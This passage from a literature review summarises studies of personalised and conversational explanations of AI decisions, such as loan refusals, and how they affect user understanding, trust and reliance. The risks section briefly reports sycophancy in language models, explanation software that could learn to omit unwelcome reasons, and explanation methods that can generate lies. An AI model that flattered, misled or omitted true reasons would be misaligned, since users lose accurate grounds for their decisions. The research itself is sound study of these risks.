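Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) focus more on the fourth step, checking, in *PONTE*. Their software uses a language model to put another tool's attribution or counterfactual into words. It stores the user's preferences for technical language, length, depth of analysis and practical advice as four numbers between 0 and 1, and changes them when the user comments on the text. If Ana's setting for technical language is 0.5 and she says the text is far too technical, the software might lower the setting to 0.3.

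Before the user sees anything, the software compares every number in the text with the tool's output and checks that the text mentions every input the counterfactual changes. A language model also judges whether the style fits the settings. If any check fails, the software tries again, up to ten times.

The checks made the explanations more complete and accurate. On diabetes data, explanations that the language model Kimi K2.5 wrote in one attempt mentioned all the required inputs 80% of the time, and the full process raised this to 99%. The numbers were right at least 96% of the time without checking and always right with it. However, the software relies on the tool's output being faithful to the model being explained, so it would repeat any wrong attribution.

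In the human evaluation, 17 people playing roles such as patient or bank officer rated the explanations' style, and their ratings mostly matched the intended settings. The evaluation did not test participants' understanding or have them make decisions using the explanations.

Most personalisation by language models is of this kind. It can make an explanation easier to read, but if the explanation gives a repayment rate, changing its tone or length won't make it answer why Ana's score was so low. The practical-advice setting in Vineis and colleagues' software comes closest to changing the form, because it shifts the text from what counted against the user to what she could change.

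### Whether choosing the questions helps

Some of the best evidence for interaction comes from a study in which users adapted the explanation themselves. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) taught participants how a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read reports that answered all the available questions at once. The other group picked questions from a menu in a chat window and saw the same answers one at a time. Both groups then predicted, without help, the model's output for people they had seen at the start of the study.

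The participants who picked questions predicted the model's behavior significantly better (p = 0.004). They didn't feel more confident or think they understood the model any better, so a questionnaire would not have shown the benefit.

The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. The researchers excluded, among others, anyone who justified a final answer with an attribute that the explanations had always described as the least important. This removes inattentive people, but it could also remove people confused by the explanations, and one group may have had more of these confused people than the other.

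Among those who picked questions, the 15 who improved most asked more questions about single attributes, such as what would happen if a person's investment results changed. They often asked first which attributes mattered most. But both they and the 15 who improved least rated answers about changing a single attribute the least useful. A system that learned from these ratings would stop offering the explanations the best learners used most.

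Giving people control over how the software generates an explanation seems to help less. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, a 2026 trial at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues asked 64 students to work out which of five unnamed inputs affected a model's output. Each student had 30 minutes and could generate unlimited counterfactuals for ten cases. The settings that determined which inputs were likely to change stayed fixed for one group, and the software varied them at random for another. The third group set them with sliders and could exclude inputs altogether.

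The groups did not differ in how well they understood the model or how satisfied they were with the explanations. The students with fixed settings thought they understood the most, while those with sliders reported the most mental effort and frustration.

With about 21 people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The students also had no reason of their own to prefer one change to another. Ana does have such a reason, and a slider could save her from reading advice she can't use.

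### Free conversation with an expert

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested a conversation without a menu. Its 120 participants saw pictures in which software had marked the areas that led an image classifier to its answer. Three classifiers gave the same answers for different reasons, and participants had to choose the most accurate one. Half then discussed an example with a human expert they believed was a chatbot. The others studied the same material alone for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the test.

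The markings came from either LIME or Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map. Participants rated their trust in the explanation method from 1 to 7.

| Explanation and activity | Right choices, before → after | Trust, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, reading alone | 37% → 40% | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, reading alone | 81% → 79% | 4.22 → 4.42 |

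The conversations improved people's choices and their trust. They also gave people information that the readers never received. Most questions were about the basics of machine learning or how the explanation method worked, and a good written introduction might have answered many of them. The form of the explanation stayed the same throughout, and the expert adapted the teaching around it.

The researchers had also picked images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, so trusting the explanations was right in this test. They acknowledge that real explanation methods are less dependable, and the experiment doesn't show whether a conversation would help people notice a misleading explanation.

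### A conversation compared with a dashboard

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured reliance as well as trust. Its 306 participants judged ten loan applications. For each one, they gave an answer, saw AI advice that was right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanations. A second could open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including attributions and counterfactuals. A third could open the same five through a scripted chat with buttons. For a fourth, the chat also drew attention to the three inputs that participants had said mattered most to their first answer. The fifth could type anything to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose an explanation and described it.

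| Explanations | Wrong first answer, right advice: switched | Right first answer, wrong advice: did not switch | Final answers correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat about the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

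All four kinds of display made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer when the advice was wrong. The language-model assistant had the largest effect, significantly larger than the dashboard's. People who used the assistant were also significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the inputs that most influenced the AI's advice, even though they spent the most time on the task.

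Understanding and trust were not significantly different between the scripted chat and the dashboard, although the abstract says the chat improved both. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.059). Accepting every piece of advice would have given 70% accuracy, which is higher than any of the five groups achieved.

The figures for wrong advice are based on at most three applications per person, and the researchers added the language-model group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan. A newer model would probably choose explanations better and describe them more accurately than GPT-4 did. It would probably also be more fluent, and He and colleagues suspect that fluency is part of the problem because it makes people think they understand more than they do.

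### User traits

Software could also adapt explanations to a user's lasting traits instead of the current question. Researchers have often considered need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Someone who scores high might want the evidence on both sides, while someone who scores low might prefer a single reason.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found little support for this. Their 288 participants each judged eight loan requests without AI, with AI predictions alone, or with predictions and one of four kinds of explanation. People with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Both groups also put the parts of the screen in the same order of importance: the applicant's details, the explanation, then the AI's prediction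 and confidence.

Earlier studies of simpler tasks, such as choosing healthy food, did find differences. Cau and Spano suggest that these differences may shrink as tasks get harder. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, people who like to weigh opposing views learned more from contrasts, so such traits may matter more for learning than for a single decision.

Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, yet counterfactuals improved their overall accuracy. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also increased participants' reliance on it and reduced their mental effort. Software that replaced any explanation users found hard to understand would have removed the counterfactuals.

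In He and colleagues' trial, people who were more inclined to trust automation in general relied more on the AI. A lender could use this trait to decide which loan officers to warn about the model's mistakes, but not to decide whether to show them a contrastive or a statistical explanation.

### Risks and attempted remedies

An adaptive system can guess the user's intent wrongly. If the lender's software took "Why was I refused?" as a request for advice, it would tell Ana to reduce her debts and never mention the missed payment. A menu of questions, as in Mindlin and colleagues' study, removes most of the guesswork, but it limits users to questions the designer thought of. Most of what Zhang and colleagues' participants asked would not have been on such a menu. Wijekoon and colleagues' "replace" follow-up lets users reject an answer to the wrong question, if they notice the mistake. The lender's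 software could also tell Ana how it interpreted her question and ask whether that is right before answering.

A second danger is that the system learns to tell people what they already believe. The risk is limited in COMPASS, which adjusts only tone, layout and detail. Software that used the same feedback to choose which reasons to give might stop mentioning applicants' missed payments if applicants rejected those explanations and accepted ones about income. Language models have a similar tendency. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people, and models trained to predict people's preferences, sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one.

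Vineis and colleagues' checks would catch a false number, but not a counterfactual that is true but misleading. Model reconciliation is stricter, because it allows only true corrections and aims them at the user's mistakes. Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati later showed that the same method can generate lies if it isn't restricted to true corrections. Another option is to reward the software for what users can do after an explanation. The lender could ask some applicants to predict the decision in a new case, and keep the explanations that lead to correct predictions.

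The persuasiveness of fluent explanations has proved harder to counter. Everyone in He and colleagues' trial committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, a common way to make people think for themselves, but they still gave up many right answers. The chat about users' own reasons was meant to prompt a more critical comparison, similar to Miller's evaluative AI, but it did not significantly improve trust or reliance over the ordinary scripted chat. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, two-sided explanations led users to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones. He and colleagues now propose, but have not yet tested, conversations that also lead users to the system's weaknesses.
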